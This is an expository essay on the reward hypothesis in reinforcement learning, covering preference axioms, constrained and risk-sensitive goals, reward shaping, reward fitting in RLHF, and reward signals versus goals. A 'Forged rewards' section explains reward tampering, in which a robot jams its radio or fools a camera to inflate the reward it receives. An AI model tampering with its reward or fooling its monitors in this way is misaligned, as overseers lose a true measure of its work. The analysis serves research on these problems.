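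Some users won't accept a robot that makes random decisions, because its behaviour is hard to explain or reproduce. But Szepesvári shows that it is NP-hard even to check whether a deterministic policy exists that meets a set of constraints. This is because the constraints can require the robot to visit every state exactly once before returning to its starting point, which is the Hamiltonian cycle problem.

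Bowling and colleagues base their objection to constrained goals on a condition they call sequential consistency. Suppose a lottery gives a history h positive probability. The condition requires that the best way to continue after h be the same whether h is only a possibility or has already happened. Independence implies this, because changing what follows h leaves the rest of the lottery unchanged. Bowling and colleagues think someone might reasonably reject independence, but that sequential consistency is much harder to give up.

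The pairs above show the conflict if a coin toss gives the robot (0, 1) on heads and a choice between (1, 0) and (3, −1) on tails. Before the toss, the best plan is to choose (3, −1) on tails, for an average of (1.5, 0). After tails, (3, −1) is infeasible, so the robot should choose (1, 0). It could stick to the original plan by remembering the slack it would have had on heads, but its choice would then depend on something that didn't happen. Similarly, in Szepesvári's example, the right q changes from ¼ to ⅔ if the chance of starting on the left falls from 0.8 to 0.6, although a robot on the left already knows where it started.

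This objection is strong when the robot acts once. It is weaker for a company with a thousand robots, because about half of them get heads and their slack makes up for the others. But the company's goal then concerns the whole fleet. The company could maximize the fleet's total reward, minus a large penalty if the fleet's actual total slack is negative. This goal assigns a utility to every outcome, so it satisfies all four axioms. With many robots and a small margin for bad luck, it leads to nearly the same behaviour as the constraint on the average.

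Methods for single rewards are still useful for a constrained goal. An algorithm can raise λ while the policy breaks the limit, lower it otherwise, and train the policy on the merged reward as it changes. Szepesvári finds that the policy must change more slowly than λ. In a small simulation, the policy then settles at the right mixture, but with the speeds reversed it keeps swinging between the two deterministic extremes. Szepesvári reads the hypothesis partly as advice to focus on problems with one objective because research on them advances faster. Constrained goals refute the claim that one fixed Markov reward is enough for every problem, but not this advice.

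### Variance as a cost

As the previous section showed, a goal that penalizes variance breaks independence as well as the fifth axiom, so no reward can match it, even with added memory. Suppose an investor wants a steady income and scores each lottery by its mean minus its variance. A guaranteed payoff of 1 scores 1. An even chance of 0 or 4 has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so it scores −2, and the investor prefers the guaranteed payoff.

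Mixing each option evenly with a guaranteed 10 reverses the preference. The guaranteed 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 10, which scores 5.5 − 20.25 = −14.75. The gamble becomes a lottery with a mean of 6 and a variance of 18, which scores 6 − 18 = −12. The variance of an even mixture is the average of the two variances plus a quarter of the squared difference between the two means. Because the gamble's mean is closer to 10, the squared difference is smaller, and this lowers the mixture's variance by more than the gamble's own variance raises it.

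A concave utility of the total, such as its square root, also discourages risk but satisfies all four vNM axioms. A Markov reward can then express the goal if the state includes the running total. Exponential utility doesn't require tracking the total if each transition can have its own multiplier.

A well-chosen utility can still share the investor's best policy. Let x be the total return, m its mean under a given policy, and m* its mean under the policy with the best score. The variance is E[x²] − m², so the score is m − E[x²] + m². Define

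u(x) = (1 + 2m*)x − x²

Expanding the squares shows that, for every policy,

score = E[u(x)] + (m − m*)² − m*²

The middle term is 0 for the best policy and can only add to the score of any other. A policy with a higher expected u would therefore score higher than the best policy, which is impossible, so the best policy maximizes expected u. By the same reasoning, any policy that ties with it on expected u is also best for the investor. This is better than the merged reward for constrained goals, which policies that broke the limit also maximized.

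The rest of the ranking can differ. If the investor can choose any of the four lotteries above, the guaranteed 1 is best, so m* = 1 and u(x) = 3x − x².

| Lottery | Mean minus variance | Expected 3x − x² |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Even chance of 0 or 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Gamble mixed with 10 | −12 | −36 |
| Guaranteed 1 mixed with 10 | −14.75 | −34 |

The guaranteed 1 ranks first in both columns, but the last two lotteries rank differently. The right utility also depends on which lotteries are available. If only the last two were on offer, m* would be 6 and the right utility would be 13x − x². The investor therefore has to know the mean of the best policy before writing down the reward, and may need a different reward in another environment.

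This goal can also make the investor reject a gamble that could only add money, which is a reason not to keep it. An even chance of 1 or 5 has a mean of 3 and a variance of 4, so it scores −1, below the guaranteed 1. The investor would therefore turn down a free chance of winning 4 more. Someone who dislikes risk but still wants more money would do better with a concave, increasing utility.

### What vector rewards add

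Bowling and colleagues report that Miura (2022) proved that vectors of Markov rewards can express strictly more than single Markov rewards. The two loading bays, which should use different label colours, are an example. With a discount of 0.9, suppose the first reward is about 0.19 for using red at the first bay, about 0.21 for using red at the second, and 0 for using blue at either. The discounted total is then 1 if the robot uses red at exactly one bay, 2 if it uses red at both, and 0 if it uses blue at both. The second reward is the negative of the first, and a policy is acceptable if its expected total is at least 1 for the first reward and at least −1 for the second. Of the four deterministic policies, only the two that use different colours meet both conditions.

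But the test also accepts a robot that tosses a coin once and then uses either red at both bays or blue at both. Its expected total is 1, although its labels always match. Independence implies that a lottery between two unacceptable policies can't be as good as an acceptable one, so this goal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues point out more generally that any goal vector rewards can express but a scalar reward can't must violate at least one of the axioms.

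The gain comes from how we compare the vectors. A lexicographic order cannot rank both acceptable policies above both unacceptable ones. If it did, the sum of the acceptable policies' values would also rank above the sum of the unacceptable policies' values, but the two sums are equal in every coordinate.

*Three Dogmas* recommends being clear about what a reward rules out and considering other ways to state goals, including constraints, risk measures and logical formulas.

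### Do people's choices count against the hypothesis?

Psychologists have found many ways in which people depart from expected utility. Bowling and colleagues reply that expressing a goal is different from the behaviour that results from pursuing it, and that their theorem covers goals that someone can express rationally. This reply works for simple mistakes. In a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, many people judged a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They made an error about probability, which is not evidence about what they want.

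The economist Maurice Allais described a harder case in 1953. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a lottery with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Replacing an 89% chance of a million with an 89% chance of nothing in both of the first two options gives the second two, so the two preferences together violate independence. *Three Dogmas* cites this paradox as a reason that independence rules out risk-sensitive objectives. That claim is too broad, because a concave utility is risk-sensitive and satisfies the axiom. However, no utility of money alone fits both of these preferences.

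Allais defended these choices as reasonable. Distinguishing goals from behaviour does not answer someone who understands the axiom and still chooses this way. Bowling and colleagues presume that goals satisfy the axioms, and this person denies that.

A defender can instead describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million may be worse than winning nothing when there was never a guarantee. If the history includes the options on offer, these are different histories and can have different utilities, so both choices can fit the axioms. This defence is convincing if the person says they care about regret. But if we add such details whenever a choice breaks independence, whether or not the person cares about them, the axiom no longer rules anything out.

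## How far preferences fix the reward function

Even when a manager's preferences satisfy every axiom, more than one reward function can represent them. An engineer needs to know which features of a reward come from the manager and which are arbitrary. The uniqueness clause of the Markov Reward Theorem covers the case with the best possible evidence, where the engineer knows the manager's preferences over all lotteries over finite histories of every length. If r and r′ both represent these preferences and both give the empty history a utility of 0, then r′ is r multiplied by a positive number.

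If the utility of the empty history were not fixed at 0, the rewards could change without changing any preference. Suppose the discount is always 0.9 and we give the empty history a utility of 10 instead. This adds 10 × 0.9ⁿ to the utility of a history with n steps, and the recursion requires each reward to rise by 10 × (1 − 0.9) = 1. The extra rewards, once discounted, add up to 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), so every history gains exactly 10 in total and no preference changes. Fixing the utility at 0 also gives the sign of a reward a meaning, because r(t) is then positive only if the manager prefers t alone to doing nothing.

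### Histories of different lengths

Comparisons between histories of the same length cannot distinguish an undiscounted reward of +1 per step from one of −1 per step. Every five-step history has a return of 5 under the first reward and −5 under the second, so all five-step histories are equally good under either reward, and the same holds for every other length. But the robot should never stop if the reward is +1 per step, and should stop at once if it is −1. Distinguishing the two rewards requires comparing histories of different lengths.

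More generally, if the discount is constant, comparisons between histories of equal length fix the reward up to a positive factor and a constant added to every step. Single transitions are histories of length one, so if rewards r and r′ both represent the preferences, they are both vNM utilities over single transitions, and r′ = ar + c with a > 0. Comparing longer histories doesn't determine c, because c adds the same amount to every history of a given length.

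The constant c can change the robot's behaviour. Adding 2 to every reward of the parcel robot makes each move worth +1 and the release worth 12. Without discounting, the quick delivery rises from 8 to 14 and the top-row delivery from 6 to 16, so the longer route becomes better. Moving in circles for twenty moves earns 20, more than either delivery. Bowling and colleagues compare policies only on histories of equal length, so with a constant discount their ranking of policies does not determine c, although the manager's preferences over histories do.

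If discounts differ between transitions, adding a constant to every reward can reverse preferences even between sequences of equal length. In the earlier example, a had a reward of 4 and a discount of 0.5, and b had a reward of 2 and a discount of 1, so ba was worth 6 and ab was worth 5. Subtracting 4 from both rewards makes ba worth −2 and ab worth −1.

### Comparisons from one starting state

An engineer may be able to ask only about trips that start at the robot's usual square. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, under additivity, the answers still determine all preferences over histories that the robot can reach from there. The engineer finds the utility of a later part of a trip by subtraction, as in the lift example.

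Under memorylessness alone, the difference also contains an unknown multiplier. If the difference for the ride to the shop is 3, the ride could have a reward of 3 that counts in full or a reward of 6 that counts for half. Comparisons from the starting square come out the same in both cases, so we can't use them to work out how the ride compares with a trip that starts somewhere else.

The subtraction also requires a utility for the first part of the trip alone, so the manager has to judge unfinished trips. If the manager compares only completed deliveries, those preferences narrow down the reward function much less.

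### Potential-based shaping

Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, a potential, to each state. Add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a constant discount. Along a history through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the additions come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so these terms cancel and leave γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

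The first term shrinks to zero if the task never ends, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. If the task ends, we set the potential after the end to 0. In both cases, the return of every complete history from s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀), so all policies keep their ranking from each state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Designers use this transformation to give a learner earlier feedback without changing the goal, a technique known as reward shaping.

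For the parcel robot, let γ be 0.9, and let the drop-off have a potential of 10 and every other state 0. Moving onto the drop-off gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, so its reward rises from −1 to 8. Releasing the parcel there loses 10, so its reward falls from 10 to 0. The two rewards give these returns:

| History | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quick delivery | −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2 | −1 + 0.9 × 8 + 0 = 6.2 |
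| Top-row delivery | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 0.6561 × 10 ≈ 3.12 | −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 8 + 0 ≈ 3.12 |
| Quick route, ending before the release | −1 − 0.9 = −1.9 | −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2 |

The shaped reward seems to give credit for arriving and none for delivering, yet it ranks all policies for the complete task in the same order as the original. The last row shows why the uniqueness theorem rules out shaping. The two rewards rank unfinished histories differently against doing nothing, so a manager who makes that comparison would reject one of the rewards.

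The deduction on leaving the drop-off is essential. If we add 9 for each arrival and deduct nothing, driving in and out forever from the square above the drop-off is worth (8 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 37, while driving in and releasing the parcel is worth 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17. With the deduction, each round trip gains 9 and then loses 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of addition changes the best policy in some environment with some original reward. The idea is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose an addition has different totals on two paths between the same two states. We can construct an environment where the robot must choose between these paths and the original reward slightly favours the one with the smaller addition. The addition then reverses the choice. A safe addition must therefore have the same total on every path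 between two given states, so it can be written as differences of a potential, using the construction for path-oblivious preferences.

### What weaker evidence leaves open

Shaping is only part of what remains open when an engineer knows the optimal actions in a single environment. We can choose any number V(s) for each state and any positive loss for each action that isn't optimal. If the expected reward for action a in state s is

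V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − loss(s, a)

with a loss of 0 for the optimal actions, then exactly those actions are optimal and V is their value. Observing that a robot avoids a fire shows that entering it carries a loss, but the loss could be 1 or 1,000.

Observing behaviour in several environments narrows this down. Suppose the robot goes round when it has a 75% chance of crossing the wet square safely, and crosses when the chance is 90%. If a quick delivery has utility 1 and a broken parcel has utility 0, the utility of the top-row delivery must lie between 0.75 and 0.9. Trying more floors would bring the estimate closer to the manager's 0.8.

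Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classify kinds of evidence about a reward function by which changes to the reward would leave the evidence the same. One such change is possible when rewards can depend on the next state. When the robot moves right from the wet square, we can add 1 to the reward if it arrives safely and subtract 3 if the parcel breaks. Safe arrival is three times as likely as breakage, so the expected reward stays the same. This change is listed as "redistribution" in the table, which combines their classes with the results above for one environment with known probabilities and a constant, known discount between 0 and 1.

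| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The numerical return of every finite history | None |
| Preferences over lotteries on histories of every length, including the empty one | Positive factor |
| The same preferences, but only between histories of equal length | Positive factor, added constant |
| Preferences over lotteries on endless histories from one state | Positive factor, shaping |
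| The value of every action under optimal play | Redistribution |
| How often an agent picks each action, if the odds depend exponentially on those values in a known way | Redistribution, shaping |
| Which actions are optimal in each state | Redistribution, shaping, the size of every loss |

No evidence from histories or behaviour reveals the reward for a transition that never occurs in it.

Whether the remaining freedom matters depends on how someone will use the reward. Shaping does not affect the choice of policy, even in another building, as long as the discount stays the same. Redistribution can affect that choice if the probabilities change. For example, if someone mops the floor and the chance of a slip falls to one in ten, the changes in the example add 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 to the expected reward for crossing.

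### Rewards fitted to human choices

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train language models, people choose between two responses at a time and an algorithm fits a reward to their choices. The usual Bradley–Terry model gives each response y a score r(y) and assumes that a person picks y over y′ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))). The algorithm fits the reward by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

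A lead of about 1.1 corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, so choice frequencies determine the size of score differences, as choices between gambles do for utilities in the vNM theorem. This means the scores measure inconsistency as well as strength of preference. If people became more careful and picked the same winner more often, its lead would grow even though their goals hadn't changed. People compare responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt changes no prediction. A poem that scores 3 for one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a recipe that scores 2 for another.

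Sometimes no set of scores fits people's preferences. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which the pooled choices of many people favour y₁ over y₂, y₂ over y₃, and y₃ over y₁, each two-thirds of the time. To match these rates, the favoured response in each pair would have to score ln 2 higher than the other, but the three differences must add up to 0. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either choice in every pair. Dong and colleagues show that a reward model that distinguishes more responses can fit people's judgments more closely but may also expose more of these cycles.

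The problem of equal lengths also reappears in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes the standard model for comparing segments of behaviour, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the discounted sum of rewards in each segment. Its dataset contains pairs of equal length, so adding a constant to every reward leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. We therefore can't tell from these data whether the robot should finish early or keep going.

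### When people judge a step by what it leads to

The fitting method also assumes that people judge a segment only by the rewards within it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, consider people who also count the value of the state where the segment ends. They prove that if such people compare single transitions from the same state, the fitted reward equals value plus a constant.

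Suppose one transition leads from s to x and another from s to y. The reward at s is the same for both, so the person's odds of preferring one to the other depend on V(x) − V(y). The fitting method models the same odds as depending on r̂(x) − r̂(y), where r̂ is the fitted reward. With unlimited data, these differences must be equal. If chains of such comparisons link all the states, r̂ and V differ by the same constant in every state. The theorem holds only if the fitted return counts the state where a transition ends. The paper's general formula omits that state because it numbers states inconsistently.

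Value already includes future rewards, so an agent that adds up values counts the same future reward again at every step. Marklund and colleagues use three states to illustrate the problem. From the common state, an attempt to move to a stepping stone succeeds with a small probability. From the stepping stone, the agent can stay or move to the goal, and from the goal it returns to the common state. If the chance of success is 1 in 15 and the reward at the goal is 20, the states have the following values, shifted by a constant so that the common state has value 0.

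| State | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stepping stone | −1 | 16.8 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 |

A full cycle takes 17 steps on average, 15 of them in the common state, and gives a true reward of 19/17 ≈ 1.1 per step, the best possible. Under the fitted reward, the cycle gives only about 2.1 per step, while staying on the stepping stone gives 16.8. An agent trained on the fitted reward therefore stays on the stepping stone forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible.

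The fitted reward does contain the right information. An agent that looked only one step ahead would go from the stepping stone to the goal, since 18.9 is more than 16.8. If the engineer knows the environment, they can recover the true rewards, up to a constant, by subtracting the best expected fitted reward at the next step from each state's fitted reward. This gives −2.1 for the stepping stone and 18.9 for the goal, and adding 1.1 to each gives the true rewards of −1 and 20. The harm comes from treating value as reward. Shaping with V as the potential would have been safe because it rewards increases in value and penalizes decreases, whereas the fitted reward rewards the level of value at every step.

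Marklund and colleagues also prove that in this example, mixing even a little value into the reward leads to the worst outcome if the goal's reward is large enough and the move from the common state is rare enough. They expect similar trouble wherever the agent can't often revisit its most rewarding states but can remain in states that lead to them. They concede that their exact definition of a mixture is probably too strict for real systems. With longer segments, the fitted reward no longer exactly equals value.

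People's judgments of where a step will lead also depend on who they think will take the next steps. Dandekar and colleagues compare a short drive along a cliff with a longer one away from it. The short drive is better for a perfect driver, but not for one who might go over the edge. In their human study, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. A reward fitted to such choices can therefore encode people's beliefs about the agent as well as the goal.

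### Splitting one score among many steps

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of one) at a time, but people usually judge the whole response. Dong and colleagues prove that token rewards can reproduce any score for whole responses, provided the model's features distinguish every prefix, or partial response. Their proof uses the same history-dependent reward as before, r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h), with the prefix as the history h, so each token's reward is the change it makes to the prefix's score u. They conclude that restricting rewards to sums over tokens doesn't reduce the range of judgments a model can fit.

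Choices between complete responses put no constraint on the scores of the prefixes, so an engineer can choose those freely. Suppose a response of four tokens has a score of 6. Here are three ways to divide it:

| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on the last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Changes between prefix scores of 1, 5, 2 and 6 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 4 | 6 |
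| Shares of 10%, 40%, 20% and 30% | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 6 |

The third token looks neutral, harmful or helpful depending on the method. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), a common form of RLHF uses the first method, plus a small penalty on every token for departing from the original model. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses shares based on positive weights that a network learns. The second method is potential-based shaping of the first, with each prefix's score as the potential.

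A reward model's final score constrains its earlier scores very little, so two models can be almost equally accurate on whole responses yet give very different rewards to individual tokens. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, points out that standard training uses only the score at the last token. With a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two responses had the higher final score 92.6% of the time, but the higher score halfway through only 51.1% of the time, which is about chance. Nikulkov then trained a second model whose score at each token also had to predict the final one. Its accuracy was 92.5% at the end and 84.7% halfway through. Its average squared change in score from one token to the next was 0.06, compared with 9.18 for the first model.

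The second model's token rewards are more useful. When a response listing the Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8, the score dropped sharply at the mistake. But this usefulness comes from the extra training condition, which makes each intermediate score an estimate of value. That estimate depends on how the response is likely to continue, so it also depends on which model is writing the response.

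The claim that a per-step reward exists is therefore true of any score for whole responses, however arbitrary, if the reward may depend on the entire prefix. Like the reward hypothesis with unlimited memory, the claim excludes nothing unless it limits what the reward may depend on. Different splits are also equivalent only without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per token, the three rows of the table have discounted totals of about 4.4, 5.1 and 5.0, so changing the split can change which response ranks higher.

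## Whether the reward signal is the agent's utility

In the warehouse, the words "reward" and "utility" can refer to four different things:

- the manager's preferences, such as liking a quick delivery better than a slow one;
- the reward function that represents those preferences, a table with 42 entries;
- the reward signal, the number that reaches the robot at each step, say by radio;
- whatever the trained robot pursues, meaning the outcomes it steers towards when it has a choice.

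The representation theorems connect the manager's preferences to the reward function. They don't guarantee that the radio works or that training produces a robot that pursues what the reward function describes.

Utility belongs to a whole history, so the signal at one step isn't a utility even when the radio works. For example, a delivery with a utility of 8 begins with two rewards of −1. To calculate utility from the rewards, the robot also needs the discounts. Bowling and colleagues consider having the designer either send the reward and the discount separately or multiply each reward by all the earlier discounts before sending it. They choose the second option, which keeps the usual one number per step.

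With this choice, the signal can differ from the reward function's value. For the manager who minds wet tracks, the reward function assigns 10 to releasing the parcel, whichever way the robot came. The signal is 10 if the robot took the top row but 4 if it crossed the wet square, because crossing that square has a discount of 0.4. The reward function is Markov, but a robot that doesn't remember its route receives different signals for what looks like the same step.

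### Reward as the agent's own goal

The textbook by Sutton and Barto, quoted in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, describes a reinforcement learning agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". We can set out the case for taking this literally as follows:

1. To have a goal is to prefer some of one's own possible experiences to others.
2. The agent's preferences satisfy the five axioms.
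3. A Markov reward therefore represents them, and the agent can compute it from its own observations.
4. The agent acts to maximize the expected sum of this reward.
5. So maximizing this reward is the agent's goal.

Bowling and colleagues use the term "subjective goals" for this setting, in which the agent that holds the preferences also does the maximizing. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 by their theorem, but step 4 is an assumption about the agent. It is true by construction for a program that plans with rewards from a table, but someone has to check it for a controller that learned its behaviour by trial and error.

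Psychologists test for something similar in animals. Abel and Ho describe experiments in which an outcome stops being rewarding, for example because the experimenter moves the water in a maze. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it was pursuing water, but if it keeps going there, it was following a habit. For the robot, we could stop giving reward for deliveries and make sure it has this information. If it goes on delivering, it was not doing so for the sake of the signal.

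Many trained systems receive no reward once they are in use. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the states an agent steers towards from the measure of success that trains it. When training stops, the agent still chooses actions, but nothing adjusts its dispositions. A parcel-delivery robot with its radio switched off may still have a goal, but it isn't increasing any signal.

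Sutton's account of goals is looser than the textbook sentence suggests. *The Definition of Intelligence* (Sutton, 2016) adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has a goal when thinking of it that way is useful for understanding its behaviour. On this account, "the robot pursues reward" and "the robot pursues deliveries" are equally good descriptions as long as they predict the same behaviour. To choose between them, we need cases where pursuing reward and pursuing deliveries would lead the robot to act differently.

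### Reward as an instruction

Abel and colleagues ask two separate questions about their designer, Alice, and her learner, Bob: what a task is, and which signal can convey it. They treat reward as an answer only to the second. Alice may understand the task in far more detail than Bob can perceive or represent, and Bob can be useful to her without sharing her goal or even knowing it.

Bowling and colleagues have a version of their theorem for this setting, which they call "objective goals". In this version, the preferences concern the designer's observations, which may include things the agent never sees. If these preferences satisfy the axioms, a reward function on the designer's observations represents them.

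To conclude that Alice should send Bob exactly this reward, we must also assume that the signal Bob receives is the output of the reward function and that Bob succeeds in maximizing it. Either assumption can be false. When people give rewards by hand, the signal often isn't the output of any fixed function of the current state. Abel and colleagues cite MacGlashan and others, who found that people's rewards tend to depend on the learner's whole policy. For example, a trainer might praise a clumsy first delivery and ignore an identical one a week later.

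### Forged rewards

The signal can also go wrong because of what the agent does, a problem known as reward tampering. Suppose the robot learns that a parcel has arrived only when a green lamp lights up. In one warehouse, releasing the parcel drops it down a chute to the customer, and a sensor in the chute turns on the lamp. In another, releasing the parcel drops it onto the lamp's switch. Both warehouses produce the same history:

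(lamp off, release), (lamp on, stop)

The robot's history is the same in both warehouses, so a utility function over its histories assigns both cases the same number. The manager likes what happened in the first warehouse and dislikes what happened in the second, so no preference over the robot's histories can express what the manager cares about. The four vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference do not help, because they constrain how someone ranks histories, and here there is only one history to rank.

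The problem is less severe within a single warehouse. At some point the robot must act differently to forge a reward than to earn one, and the histories in Bowling and colleagues' framework include actions. The manager could therefore penalize the action that presses the switch. But the manager would have to foresee every method of forgery, and the same action might be legitimate work in another building.

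Objective goals help if the manager can watch the chute with a camera. The reward function then applies to what the camera shows, and a parcel on the switch earns nothing. However, the number still has to reach the robot. Suppose that in one move, with the usual reward of −1, the robot can jam its radio so that it reads 10 at every later step. Over 20 steps without discounting, the totals are:

| Behaviour | Total by the reward function | Total of the numbers received |
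|---|---|---|
| Deliver quickly, then stop | 8 | 8 |
| Jam the radio, then stop | −1 | −1 + 19 × 10 = 189 |

The theorem ranks policies by the reward function, so delivering is better than jamming the radio. A robot that maximizes the numbers it receives will jam the radio anyway. A robot that predicts what the camera will show and applies the reward function to that prediction has no reason to touch the radio, although it could still gain by fooling the camera. So once the robot can reach its own receiver, "maximize reward" could mean maximizing the numbers it receives or maximizing the reward function, and the manager wants the second.

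### A limited learner may need a different reward

The remaining premise was that the learner succeeds in maximizing the reward it receives. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, studied learners with limited time. They started from animals, whose reward signals come from inside the body, for example from the dopamine system, while evolution favours whatever leads to reproduction. They defined the best reward function for a learner as the one that maximizes

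E[F(h)]

where h is the history of the learner's whole life in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is its fitness. The learner never receives F. It learns only from the reward.

In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps in a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating satisfied its hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but the animal couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 per step. The corners changed from one life to the next, so the animal had to learn where to go. It did so by Q-learning, with a discount of 0.99. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one was:

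| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

This reward penalizes thirst by 0.04 when the animal is hungry, although water has no fitness value of its own. Every reward function that did better than the best one based on fitness alone also penalized thirst. The size of the penalty mattered too, because the animal drank too much and ate too little if the rewards made quenching thirst too attractive.

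A second experiment used two boxes that held food. The animal had to open a closed box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the animal could not gain fitness in that time. The best of 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than doing nothing (−0.01 instead of −0.05 for a hungry animal). Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and could exploit the food as soon as it arrived, whereas animals with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

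Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied other limits. In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for worms at the ends of three corridors but couldn't see a worm until it reached it. The bird planned far ahead but had no memory of which corridors it had just searched. A different reward largely made up for the missing memory. It gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place.

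| Agent | Worms eaten per step |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 |
| Acting at random | 0.0060 |
| Rewarded for eating and for less recent actions | 0.0745 |
| Able to remember and plan without these limits | 0.1153 |

With the designer's own standard as its reward, the bird did about 700 times worse than a bird that moved at random. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The extra reward helped at intermediate planning depths. At eight steps or more, enough to reach any worm, no reward could improve on the designer's own. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a different reward.

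These results are compatible with the representation theorems. A learner that receives reward r is itself a history-dependent policy, π(r). The designer's preferences rank all such policies, so the designer should send the r whose π(r) ranks highest. The theorems identify a reward that represents these preferences, but they do not imply that sending that reward produces the highest-ranked π(r). Someone who inferred the designer's preferences from the bird's reward would conclude that the designer cared mainly about variety.

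### Reward as notation

Abel and Ho treat rewards as the form of a goal and an ordering of policies as its meaning, which lets them avoid the question of what the agent wants. Two reward functions with the same ordering have the same meaning, like an active and a passive sentence about the same event. Potential-based shaping, for example, changes the form of a goal but keeps its meaning.

Abel and Ho also want goals to combine as words do, so that the meaning of a compound goal depends on the meanings of its parts. In their example, a rat can fetch a big cheese and a small blue one, or the same big cheese and a small pink one. If we average the two routes, the rat walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones, but it collects all three if we combine the goals before planning. This is a good reason to represent goals separately from behaviour.

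But adding reward functions doesn't combine meanings in this way. Suppose one manager's reward is 1 for visiting the shop and 0 for the storeroom, and another's is the reverse. The sum makes the robot indifferent between the two. Doubling the first manager's rewards changes none of that manager's preferences, so in Abel and Ho's terms the meaning is the same, yet the new sum sends the robot to the shop. The meaning of the sum depends on the scale of each part, which the preferences don't determine, so someone has to decide how much weight each manager gets.

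A further difficulty is that rewards with the same meaning can have very different effects on a learner. Suppose an aisle has ten squares. The robot starts at the left end, and moving right from the last square delivers the parcel for a reward of 10. All other rewards are 0, and the discount is 0.9. Under the best policy, the squares are worth 3.87, 4.30 and so on up to 9 and 10. Write V for the value of a square. We can shape the reward with V as the potential, or with −V:

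| Move | Original reward | Potential V | Potential −V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, before the last square | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, from the last square | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Left, from a square worth V | 0 | −0.19V | 0.19V |
| Left, into the wall at the start | 0 | −0.1V | 0.1V |

All three rewards rank all policies for the complete task in the same order. Suppose a robot learns from each reward by Q-learning. It starts with every estimate at 0, always takes the action with the highest estimate, and breaks ties at random.

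With potential V, the estimate for moving right stays at 0, and the estimate for moving left drops below 0 after one try. The robot therefore makes at most ten wrong moves in total, one in each square. With the original reward, it wanders at random until its first delivery, which takes 110 moves on average, and it then learns only about the last square. It learns about one more square with each later delivery. With potential −V, moving left is rewarded immediately. Once the robot goes left from a square, it prefers going left there and never gets past that square. It makes a delivery only if its first ten choices are all "right", which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

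A robot that sometimes explored at random could still learn from the unhelpful reward, but it would have to overcome this pull to the left. The helpful potential isn't realistic either, since a designer who knew V would already have solved the problem. Still, the example shows that the numerical rewards have effects that the preference ordering doesn't determine.

In the experiment with hunger and thirst, Singh and colleagues also compared rewards that were positive when the animal wasn't hungry and 0 otherwise with rewards that could take any two values. In a life of fixed length with a constant discount, rewards of 1 and 0 rank policies the same way as rewards of 0.9 and −0.1. Yet the best reward without negative values did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suggest that negative rewards helped because the animal's initial estimates were close to 0, so whatever it had tried looked worse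 than what it hadn't, and it explored more.

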